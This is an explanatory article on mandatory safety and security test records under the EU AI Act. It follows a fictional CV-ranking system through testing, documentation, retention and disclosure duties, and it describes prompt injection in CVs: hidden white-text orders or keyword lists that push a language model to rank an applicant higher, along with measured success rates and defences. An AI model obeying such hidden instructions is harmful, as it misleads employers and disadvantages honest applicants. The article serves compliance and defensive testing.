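# Mandatory records of safety and security testing for high-risk AI systems

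## What are safety and security test records, and why would a law require them?

Safety and security test records document a developer's own attempts to make an AI system fail. A full record covers what the developer tested and how, who ran the test, every result, and what the developer did in response. Some laws now require developers to create these records, keep them and show them to regulators. The main example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024. Its duties for the systems it regulates most strictly have not started yet because an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

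The example throughout is a made-up CV-ranking system that a software company sells to employers. An employer uploads a job advertisement and a batch of CVs. The system extracts the text of each CV, adds the software company's instructions, and sends everything to a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), which the software company rents from an AI developer. The model returns a list of candidates, best first, and a recruiter reads the top of it.

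The model receives its instructions and the CVs as one stream of text, so an applicant can type an order to it in white letters on a white page, and the model may obey. This is called prompt injection. A British recruiter, Louis Taylor, found a line addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's CV, and noticed it only because he had turned all the text black, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those injections contained no order, only hidden material such as extra skills.

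The AI Act assigns a role to each organisation involved with this product. The software company is a provider, which the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The Act strictly regulates high-risk AI systems, which are systems that have certain uses or are safety parts of regulated products. The CV-ranking system is high-risk because filtering job applications is on the Act's list of such uses. The AI developer that rents out the language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model. If that model is among the most capable, the Act classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk and gives the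 AI developer, not the software company, extra testing and reporting duties.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, deliberately tries to make a system fail, misbehave or lose its safeguards, for example by hiding an instruction in white text in a CV. Security testing looks for weaknesses in the software, data, model files and infrastructure around the system, such as whether an outsider could open the database of applications or rewrite the company's instructions to the model. The Act's list of definitions includes neither term, and the two overlap. A hidden instruction in a CV is an attack on the model's behaviour, but it is also a form of prompt injection, which OWASP, a software security project, ranks first among its risks for applications built on language models.

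### One test, from plan to repair

The figures for the company's own test below are invented. Those with a researcher's name attached are real.

Before running anything, the testers write a plan. Under the plan, they make up ten equally good CVs for an IT support job and choose one to alter. In each of 100 rounds, they shuffle the CVs and have the system rank them four times, presented in the same order each time: twice with no hidden text, once with a hidden instruction in the chosen CV, and once with a hidden list of skills copied from the job advertisement. They include the skills list because Zhang and colleagues found that trick to be more common, and a test with only hidden instructions would miss it. The two rankings without hidden text show how far a CV moves by chance. The system fails if either kind of hidden text lifts the chosen CV by three or more places in more than 5 of the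 100 rounds.

Most of this design follows *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also ranked ten synthetic résumés over 100 rounds. It measured the rank gain, a résumé's place without the added text minus its place with it, and the success rate, the share of rounds with a gain above zero. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) used scores instead of places. It counted an attack as successful if the model followed the hidden instruction, if the résumé scored more than 10 points out of 100 higher than it did without the hidden text, or if the verdict moved up to the most favourable class.

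The planning step produces a dated document that states the pass mark. The date helps show that the tester chose the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester could always choose one that the system meets, which is why the AI Act requires metrics and thresholds to be defined in advance.

Running the test leaves much more: the ten CV files, the exact hidden text, the order of the CVs in each round, the company's instructions, the name and version of the language model, its settings, and all 400 rankings. This can look like hoarding. But Baxi and colleagues' results show how much hangs on details that a tidy-minded person might throw away. They tried a flattering sentence about the candidate and, separately, an order to rate the candidate above all others. Among equally qualified applicants, the success rates were:

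| Language model | Flattering sentence | Order to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.2% | 85.4% |

A note that reads "hidden-text attack, ten CVs, 100 rounds" is consistent with all four numbers. The result also depends on how many CVs in the pool carry the added text. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage fell towards zero once roughly 80% or more of them did, so a tester who alters eight CVs out of ten will find a small effect and could underestimate the risk.

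In the made-up test, the hidden order raises the CV's ranking in 58 rounds out of 100 and the skills list does so in 21, so the system fails on both. The testers file a defect report with the tally and the rankings behind it, and the company's engineers make two repairs, both of which Barach describes. They discard any text that a person could not see on the page, and they put the rest of the CV between markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. The records from this step are the changed code, the reasons for the change and the name of whoever approved it.

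The testers then run the original plan again on the repaired version. The order succeeds in 2 rounds out of 100 and the skills list in 4, which is a pass, but they still have to check how the repair affects honest applicants. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that defences written into the prompt cut attacks by 10.1% but raised false rejections by 12.5%. Retraining the model did somewhat better, cutting attacks by 15.4% and raising false rejections by 10.4%. So the testers also feed the repaired system 200 honest CVs. Six lose real content because the applicants used very pale grey type. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable and sign the decision. If the record stopped at the successful retest, it would omit the applicants harmed by the repair.

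### Four documents that are easy to confuse

Everything the testers kept is the raw test record. Three other documents sit near it, and discussions of "AI records" often run them together.

| Document | What it holds for the CV-ranking system | Who normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test record | The plan, the doctored CVs, every ranking, the repair, the retest | The provider's own staff |
| Technical documentation | The file that the provider draws up to show that the system complies with the AI Act, including its test methods and results | Authorities |
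| Public system card | A few pages for customers and the press on what the system does and how it did in tests | Anyone |
| Operational log | Automatic entries from real use, such as "3 March, 10:42, 212 CVs ranked" | The provider and the deployer |

Technical documentation is mostly summary, although the Act also requires it to include test logs and signed test reports, so some of the raw record ends up in the file. A summary can be true and still leave out the fact that a reader most needs. Barach's headline result illustrates this. Across 104 documents, every injected résumé succeeded against the undefended pipeline and none succeeded against the defended one, and putting the CV text between markers was enough by itself to stop every attack. However, the screening model in that benchmark was a simulation that checked for instructions only in text outside the markers, so the markers could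 hardly have failed. A careful reader can see this because Barach sets out the procedure step by step. Someone who read only the headline result could not, and would probably expect far more of the markers than Mu and colleagues' results on prompt-based defences justify.

A system card is further from the evidence. The developer writes it for the public and decides what to include, unless a law specifies the contents. Even an honest system card can lack the detail an inspector needs to find out what happened in a specific round of testing.

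The operational log is the record most easily confused with test records, partly because the AI Act's article on logging, Article 12, is titled "Record-Keeping". According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and to help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. For the CV-ranking system, the log would cover real employers ranking real applicants, from 2 December 2027, when the article starts to apply to hiring systems. It would not include the white-text test that the company ran before it sold any licences.

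The Act requires operational logs to be kept for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* gives the period for technical documentation as ten years from the day the system goes on the market. A company that mistakes its test evidence for logs might, in good faith, delete it nine and a half years early.

### Why a law would require the records

A sensible company would keep test records even without a law, because its engineers need a record of problems to fix them. The case for a legal duty is that outsiders will later need more from those records than the engineers need now.

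Records are needed partly because an investigation can come long after the tests. The Act is enforced against the software company by a market surveillance authority, which checks products and AI systems already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. If a rejected applicant complains in 2029 about a system that the company tested in early 2028, the authority can, and perhaps should, attack the system itself, but it will be attacking the 2029 version. By then the company has rewritten its instructions to the model several times, and the AI developer has replaced the underlying model. The authority often has to judge what the company knew about hidden text on the day it started selling the system, and a new test cannot establish that.

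The company also chooses what to report. Before selling a hiring system, the provider assesses its compliance itself by examining its own technical documentation. A provider that built its system on GPT-4o-mini and had both of Baxi and colleagues' results for that model could truthfully report that hidden text succeeded in 7.4% of rounds and leave out the 59.7% result. An outsider could detect the omission from the full set of runs, but not from the report alone. A detailed record of a known failure is also awkward for a company to have in a later dispute, so without a legal duty to keep one, a cautious company may well write less down.

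A law might also require records because information can disappear before anyone knows it is needed. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for providers of general-purpose models, is dated 10 July 2025 in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers only models with systemic risk. Recital (j) of that chapter says that information about what could lead up to a serious incident, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider learns of the incident. Providers therefore need to document it beforehand.

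This argument is about incident information, but it applies fairly well to test records too, including those of a company that ranks CVs. The company's records could disappear without anyone hiding them, because the doctored CVs are on a contractor's laptop, the company keeps only the latest version of its instructions to the model, and the discussion of the six pale-grey CVs took place in a chat channel that deletes messages after 90 days.

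### Testing, recording, retaining and disclosing

Mandatory test records involve four separate obligations: to test, to record the test, to keep the record, and to disclose it. A law can impose any of these without the others, and each omission creates a different risk.

If the law requires only testing, the software company complies by running its 100 rounds, even if it writes down only "passed after repair". If the law also requires the company to record its tests but not to keep the records, the company can delete them the week after launch. A duty to keep records without a duty to make them is weaker still, because the company only has to keep for ten years whatever papers it happens to have, which may be none. If an authority can demand records that the company never had to make or keep, the company can lawfully hand over a two-page summary.

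The AI Act puts these four duties in separate articles, which is one reason people misread it. For high-risk systems, Article 9 covers testing, Article 11 covers technical documentation, Article 18 covers keeping that documentation, and Article 16 requires the provider to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Act also splits its rules on operational logs between Article 12, which requires that the system be able to produce them, and Article 19, which requires the provider to keep those under its control.

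Disclosure varies most between regimes, which differ in who receives the record and whether the company must send it without being asked. The software company must keep its documentation available to the authorities, who may never ask for it. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to sending a risk report, the Model Report, to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) before a model goes on the market, even if no one has asked for it. Disclosure to the public goes further, and is risky for raw test records because the company's file contains the exact hidden text that beat its system in 58 rounds out of 100, and some employers may still be running the old version.

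## What must providers of high-risk systems record under the EU AI Act?

No article of the AI Act lists the test records that the software company must keep. The requirements are spread across separate articles on testing, documentation and retention, along with Article 15, which describes the resilience that the tests must check, and Article 17, which requires written procedures for testing and record-keeping. Together, these articles require the company to keep test logs and signed test reports until the late 2030s. They do not specify how detailed these records must be, or plainly require anyone to test the system by attacking it.

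### From the first test to the ten-year file

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuing process of finding risks and reducing them until the provider judges the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, tests must ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other technical requirements, and must help the provider choose its risk management measures. The provider may test at any stage of development but must test before the system goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

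The company's pass mark, at most 5 successful attacks in 100 rounds, is a threshold of this kind. Article 9 does not specify how confident the company must be that the system meets it. After the repair, the hidden skills list still succeeded in 4 rounds, which is a pass. But even if the attack's true success rate were almost 10%, about one test in 40 would show 4 successes or fewer. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, the company could allow at most one success in 100 rounds. Article 9 seems to permit either rule, as long as the company chose it beforehand and can defend it as appropriate to the system's purpose.

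Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but white text in a CV fits the words "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Article 15 itself requires very little paperwork. The provider must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity too, so an employer that buys the system should at least learn those.

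The real paperwork begins with Article 11. The provider has to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and make it clear and comprehensive enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The made-up test would spread across several of its points:

| What the company has | Where it belongs in Annex IV |
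|---|---|
| The version of the rented language model and how the company adapted it | Points 1(c) and 2(a), on software versions and third-party tools |
| The test plan, the pass mark, a description of the ten CVs, and the reports on the test and the retest | Point 2(g), on testing |
| The decision to accept that six honest CVs lose some text | Point 2(b), on trade-offs between technical solutions |
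| The filter for invisible text and the markers around each CV | Point 2(h), on cybersecurity |
| The reasons for measuring success by places gained | Point 4, on whether the metrics suit the system |
| Any later repair, made while the system is on sale | Point 6, on changes over the system's lifecycle |

Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning a set of written policies, procedures and instructions. These must cover the tests the company runs before, during and after development, how often it runs them, and "record-keeping of all relevant documentation and information". That last phrase is the broadest on records in these articles, but probably also the weakest, because the company writes the procedure and decides what counts as relevant. The procedure still has some force once written. If the company's manual tells testers to save every ranking and an inspector finds only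 a summary, the company has broken its own rules and will have to explain why.

Article 18 sets the ten-year retention period. In the Future of Life Institute's text of the article, it applies to the technical documentation, the quality management documents, any changes that a notified body approved, any decisions it issued, and the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system complies. A notified body is an independent organisation authorised to assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Raw test data is not on the list, so the ten-year requirement covers the 400 rankings only if they count as part of the technical documentation.

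The ten years also run from the day the system goes on the market, not from the day of the test. If the company starts selling in January 2028 and tests an update in January 2036, it could, on a literal reading, throw away the new report two years later. Article 18 does not make clear whether "up to date" documentation includes versions the company has since replaced. An investigator looking into a rejection in 2029 would need the 2029 version of the file.

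The Act requires each member state to set rules for keeping the documents available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the same ten years.

### Why operational logs get only six months

Article 12 sets minimum contents for the operational logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for other high-risk systems, such as those that rank CVs. The online guide *record keeping* also concludes that the Act generally doesn't specify what to log, and tells developers to work this out from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

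Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. This minimum is shorter than the ten years for test records, plausibly because operational logs can contain the personal data of real applicants, while the company's test record covers ten fictional people.

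A company can still delete evidence that a tester would want once the short retention period ends. Suppose that in May 2028 a recruiter reports that a hidden instruction pushed a weak candidate to the top of the list. The operational log may hold the only trace of that ranking. If the company reproduces the attack and includes the log entry in its test report, the ten-year rule covers the evidence. If it fixes the fault without doing this, it can lawfully delete the entry by the end of the year.

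### What point 2(g) covers, and what it leaves open

Point 2(g) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* covers the testing procedures, the metrics, information about the test data and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". This is much stricter than a duty to summarise, because a company must file its logs as well as its final score, and its unfavourable reports as well as its favourable ones. The signature also identifies someone who can later explain or answer for each report.

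However, the Act does not define "test log" or "test report", so the required level of detail is unclear. A log could hold all 400 rankings, or it could hold 100 lines that each read "attack failed" or "attack succeeded". The word "all" applies to the reports but not clearly to the logs. For test data, the annex requires only information and "main characteristics", which suggests that the company could describe its doctored CVs without filing them. An inspector would then know that the company tried hidden orders, but would lack the exact wording needed to repeat the test.

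Point 2(g) does not mention raw outputs, so whether they belong in the file depends on how broadly one reads "logs". A company can reasonably argue that a table of successes and failures is a log. That argument is less convincing for a language model than for older software, because the same input can produce a different ranking the next day, leaving the original output as the only proof of what happened.

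Failed attempts are harder still, partly because the phrase can mean either attacks that did not work or tests that the system failed. A tester might try thirty wordings of the hidden order by hand before one beats the system, and the annex covers the unsuccessful wordings only if somebody logged them or wrote a report. The first run, in which the hidden order worked in 58 rounds out of 100, is an example of a test that the system failed. The annex's phrase "all test reports" suggests that the record should include that run.

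The better reading of the Act is that a failed test belongs in the technical documentation, because the retest makes little sense without it and Annex IV separately requires a record of the steps by which the provider developed the system. A company could make two arguments for leaving it out. Article 11 says the documentation has to demonstrate that the system complies, and the version that failed never went on sale. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before sale from the Act. That exclusion cannot be complete, since Article 9 requires tests before sale, but a company might use it to label its bad results as early experiments. No court has ruled on this, because the duty has not yet taken effect.

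The full text of point 2(h) is "cybersecurity measures put in place". On its own, it requires a list of defences but no evidence that they work. The company could write that it restricts access to its database of applications without mentioning the tester who got in anyway. But point 2(g) also covers metrics for compliance with the Act's other technical requirements, including cybersecurity. A report on a tester's attempted break-in is a test report, so it should go into the file under 2(g).

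The EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but Articles 9 and 15 do not use the term for high-risk systems. A duty to attack high-risk systems can still be inferred. Tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include resistance to attack, and it is hard to see how a provider could show that its system resists hidden text without testing it on some. However, Article 15 requires measures against particular attacks only "where appropriate", and a provider might rely on a design review or an automatic scan instead. The case for a duty to attack seems strong for a system that reads text from strangers. Even if this duty exists, the Act does not specify how many attacks the provider must try, how skilled the testers must be, or whether they may be the people who built the system.

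### How the Spanish supervisor fills the gaps

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has given companies more detailed advice in guides that came out of a Spanish pilot scheme, in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guides are not legally binding and are meant to help until European standards arrive. AESIA last revised them on 10 December 2025, before the EU amended the Act.

Guide 15, on technical documentation, explains Annex IV phrase by phrase. For the test logs and signed reports, AESIA (2025) asks for at least the date, the version of the data, the version of the AI system, the results and the signature of the people responsible. Recording both versions improves on the Act's wording because it links a result to the data and system that produced it. The minimum is still low, since a signed line reading "14 January 2028, CV set 3, system 1.4, passed" contains all five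 items but leaves out the hidden text, the number of attempts and the model's settings.

Other parts of the guide go further. The provider should list its experiments and the criteria for judging them, record changes to its test data, and compare test results before and after each update. A company that followed this advice would find it hard to leave out the 58 successful attacks, because they are the results from before the update. The guide also expands the five words of point 2(h) into a list of what the provider should file: its cybersecurity plan, the assets it has to protect, the people who deal with those assets, the weaknesses it found, and the controls it applied against poisoned data, adversarial attacks and flaws in the model.

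AESIA's guide illustrates trade-offs with a fictional system that decides who receives public aid. The provider accepts slightly more wrongful grants so that fewer eligible families lose aid by mistake. AESIA tells the provider to record which requirements were in tension, why it had to compromise, how the compromise works and what its consequences are. The six pale-grey CVs need the same kind of record.

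According to the guide, the provider should protect the file against loss, corruption and unauthorised changes for the whole ten years. In one of its examples, a start-up keeps its documentation in an internal wiki, backs it up to the cloud, and deposits the access details for the backup with a notary.

Guide 11, on cybersecurity, comes closest to requiring red teaming. AESIA (2025) recommends that one team (the blue team) develop the model while another (the red team) attacks it, with full, partial or no knowledge of how it works. It also recommends penetration tests, which are attempts to break in, and automated attack tests from the start of development. In the aid system example, the red team writes automated attacks that run again whenever the blue team changes the model, and adds to them as new weaknesses become known. The CV company could likewise rerun its 100 rounds after each change,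 which would give it a dated result for every version.

The guide also helps interpret the word "unauthorised" in Article 15. A company might argue that a job applicant is not an "unauthorised" third party, because applicants are allowed to upload CVs. AESIA takes a broader view and counts attacks by users, "legitimate or not". However, much of the guide's technical advice is about systems that sort inputs into categories, such as face recognition, and its list of main threats does not include prompt injection. For current threats, it refers readers to OWASP's lists, which cover prompt injection.

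AESIA's Guide 12 covers record-keeping. Its references include ISO 15489-1, a general records management standard, which suggests that little AI-specific material was available. The Spanish original also names prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard that covers logging.

Following AESIA's guides does not fully protect a company. A Spanish inspector would probably find it awkward to fault a provider for following them, but an inspector in another country has no obligation to follow them.

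### What the European standards could add

The Act relies on harmonised standards for the detail, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following a draft standard, marked prEN, does not create this presumption.

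The harmonised standards are late. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, and AESIA's guide still listed the logging draft as under development that December. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gave delayed standards as a main reason for postponing the duties. The delay creates uncertainty and also adds paperwork, because under point 7 of Annex IV a provider that applies harmonised standards can list them, while a provider with no standards to apply has to describe in detail how it met each requirement.

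The most relevant draft standard for the white-text test is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, which is meant to turn Article 15's short passage on attacks into technical specifications. It will fill the largest gap in Annex IV if the final version sets out which attacks providers should try and what they should record. If it mainly lists defences, the company will know what to build but not how to prove that it works.

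*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that the Act's terms do not match those in the research a provider would use to comply with it. The Act uses "robustness" for resistance to errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate attacks. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both, and call resistance to attacks "adversarial robustness". The Act also does little to define its terms.

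The wording supports this objection. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, and it is not obvious which is stricter. The Act requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that passage does not mention cybersecurity. The split is also awkward in practice, because a CV with accidentally scrambled text is a robustness problem, while a CV with an instruction hidden by the applicant is a cybersecurity problem. The company may well find both with the same test, and then has to decide which requirement the result belongs to.

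Standards can resolve part of the objection by defining the terms, choosing the measurements and specifying which attacks to try. They will probably keep the split, since a separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. They are unlikely to define "appropriate" for a particular product, because the same standards have to cover both hiring software and medical devices. The company, and later the authority, will probably still have to decide whether 5 successes in 100 is good enough for ranking CVs.

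The 2026 amendments simplify compliance for AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices. If such a system meets that law's essential security requirements and its declaration of conformity covers them, the AI Act treats it as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A provider could then rely on security work it has already done. This treatment does not extend to accuracy, robustness or the rest of the technical documentation.

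### When the duties start

The Official Journal of the European Union gives two start dates for these duties in place of the original 2 August 2026. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because they appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. This date applies to the CV-ranking system. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, covered by the laws in Annex I.

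Different rules will apply to some products. Where an Annex I product law already gives equal protection, the Commission can limit many of these duties, including those on testing, documentation and retention, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The amendments also move machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act and into its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028. The articles it must carry over include Article 17 on quality management and Article 19 on logs but not Article 18, so how long a manufacturer must keep its test evidence will depend on the machinery rules.

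The technical documentation must include a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Commission's guidance on that plan, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves the software company three months to use it before the deadline.

### Simpler paperwork for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises may give the Annex IV information in less detail, on a simplified form that the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendments extend this to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but employ fewer than 750 people and have either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Many sellers of hiring software will probably qualify.

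Article 17's quality management requirements already have to be applied in proportion to a provider's size. The amendments also let small and medium-sized firms meet certain parts of them in a simplified way, if they have no partner or linked companies. Previously, only the smallest firms could do this. Small mid-caps are covered by the proportionality rule but can't use the simplified approach.

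These changes simplify the paperwork without reducing the duty to test. Article 9 has no exception for small firms, and Article 18 requires every provider to keep its documentation for ten years. It is unclear from the amended text whether a small firm can use the form in place of its test logs and signed reports or only in place of the long descriptions around them. If the form has a single box for "test results", a company with 60 employees might file one paragraph where a larger competitor files every report. The smaller company would still be wise to keep its original logs and reports, because Article 21 lets an authority request all the information needed to demonstrate compliance.

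### Systems already on the market

A system that reaches the market before these duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

For the software company, this makes 1 December 2027 an attractive launch date. Selling a first licence that day could exempt it from all these duties, possibly for years, while a competitor that launched two days later would need the full file. The exemption is limited for software, however, because the company's instructions to the model and the model itself keep changing. Sooner or later one of those changes will be significant, and the company will then have to comply fully, including with the assessment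 that normally comes before sale.

The amended Act does not define a "significant" change in design. Orrick describes the exemption as lasting until someone has "substantially modified" the system, but the Act defines substantial modification separately and does not use that term for this exemption. A company that relies on the exemption would do well to record each design change and why it considers the change minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

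### When a change calls for new tests and records

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system already covered by the Act is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider must then show again, with current tests and documentation, that the system meets the requirements.

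The definition rewards planning. A provider can describe changes in advance under point 2(f) of Annex IV, and a change that it has planned for in this way is not a substantial modification. But the provider still has to test it, because point 2(g) expressly includes test logs and reports on such pre-determined changes. Applied to the CV-ranking system, the rules would probably work like this:

| Change | Likely result |
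|---|---|
| The company corrects a spelling mistake on the results screen | No new assessment and no new attack tests |
| The company moves to a newer version of the rented model, as its file planned, and repeats the 100 rounds | No new assessment, but new test logs and signed reports |
| The company switches to another model without having planned it, and hidden orders start to work again | New assessment, with new tests and updated documentation |
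| The company starts selling the system for choosing which employees to promote | New assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |

The definition is hard to apply in the third case because the company cannot tell whether a new model affects compliance until it has tested it. In practice, it has to run the tests to find out whether the law requires them. "Affects" could also include improvements. If a new kind of hidden text appears and the company rushes out an unplanned filter, a strict reader could call the filter a substantial modification because it changes how well the system resists attack. It would be strange if the rule slowed urgent repairs, and the company can largely avoid this problem by describing this type of repair in advance, along with the test each repair must pass.

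Providers must also record relevant smaller changes, because the documentation has to stay up to date and point 6 of Annex IV requires a description of such changes. AESIA asks for the date, the new version, the reason for the change and the test results before and after. The Act itself does not require a retest after every small change. Providers set the frequency of testing in the procedures they write under Article 17.

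Other companies can also change the system. The AI developer may update the rented model without asking anyone, so Article 25 requires the developer and the software company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the software company needs to comply. A sensible agreement would include notice of new versions early enough for the software company to repeat the 100 rounds. An employer that makes a substantial modification, for example by rebuilding the ranking step around another model, becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the testing and record-keeping duties. The software company must then supply sufficient technical documentation, access for testing and an account of the system's known limitations and failure modes, which here would include white text.

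## What must developers of the most capable general-purpose models record?

A separate part of the AI Act requires the developer that rents out the language model to keep its own records. If the model is among the most capable, the Act explicitly requires the developer to attack it and document the attacks, but is less strict about raw evidence than it is for high-risk systems. The developer can mostly file descriptions, while the seller of a hiring system that uses the model has to file test logs and signed reports.

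### Why these models have separate rules

The duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, but the same general-purpose model can rank CVs for one customer and write software for another. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that general-purpose models have separate duties because other companies may build many products on one model, and they need to understand it both to use it and to meet their own legal obligations.

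The extra duties for models with systemic risk are aimed instead at what the European Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

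Every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include discrimination, which could include unfair hiring. But most of the testing will probably concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, so its results may be of little use to a company that ranks CVs.

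### What the Act itself requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of all general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, and keep it up to date, covering the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. They must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also give companies that want to build on the model a second, much less detailed set of information. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

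For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". They must document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Section 2 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of the file. Its first point requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including the results, criteria, metrics and the method for finding the model's limitations. The second requires, "where applicable", a detailed description of the measures put in place for adversarial testing. Read literally, the second point covers who attacked the model and under what arrangements, but not what they found. The first point almost certainly covers those findings, since Article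 55 makes adversarial testing part of evaluation. Neither point mentions logs, dates or signatures, all of which Annex IV requires from the software company.

Article 53 doesn't set a retention period. A developer based outside the EU needs a representative in the EU who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, as with high-risk systems. For a developer based in the EU, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models sets no period, and the ten years come from the Code.

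### What goes into the Model Report

The Code explains in more detail how developers can follow these short provisions. Measure 7.3, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires the Model Report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The developer must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it drew out the model's full abilities. It must also compare the scores across versions of the model and, where possible, with human scores. Other parts of the report cover the limitations of the safeguards, why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would make that conclusion wrong.

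The developer also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a "sufficiently large number" if the AI Office later asks for more. The samples let a reader check whether the scoring makes sense, but they are much less useful for finding rare failures. If a developer makes 2,000 attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack and 20 succeed, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including at least one success. The AI Office would need about 280 samples to have a 95% chance.

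The Code partly covers this problem. The 20 successes would appear in the results, and the developer must supply any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. But the developer decides which runs are material and draws the random sample, and the Code doesn't require it to explain how.

The developer must also include reports by independent external evaluators and security reviewers in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. If no external evaluator took part, the developer must justify that.

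The copy that the AI Office receives when the model goes on the market can contain only the redactions that national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

Measure 7.6 requires developers to update the report whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for acceptable risk no longer holds. A serious incident, a near miss or a better test method could be grounds. If a deliberate change to the model, such as giving it new tools, undermines the case, the developer must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or another exception applies.

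Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The AI Office receives every version and can compare them, so a developer can't secretly rewrite its earlier reasoning. An inspector who first opens the software company's file in 2029 has no earlier copies to check it against.

### Reproducible tests, attacked safeguards and outside testers

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the quality standard for evaluations, which includes reproducibility. The Code defines this as the ability to get consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other people can check or improve on the results.

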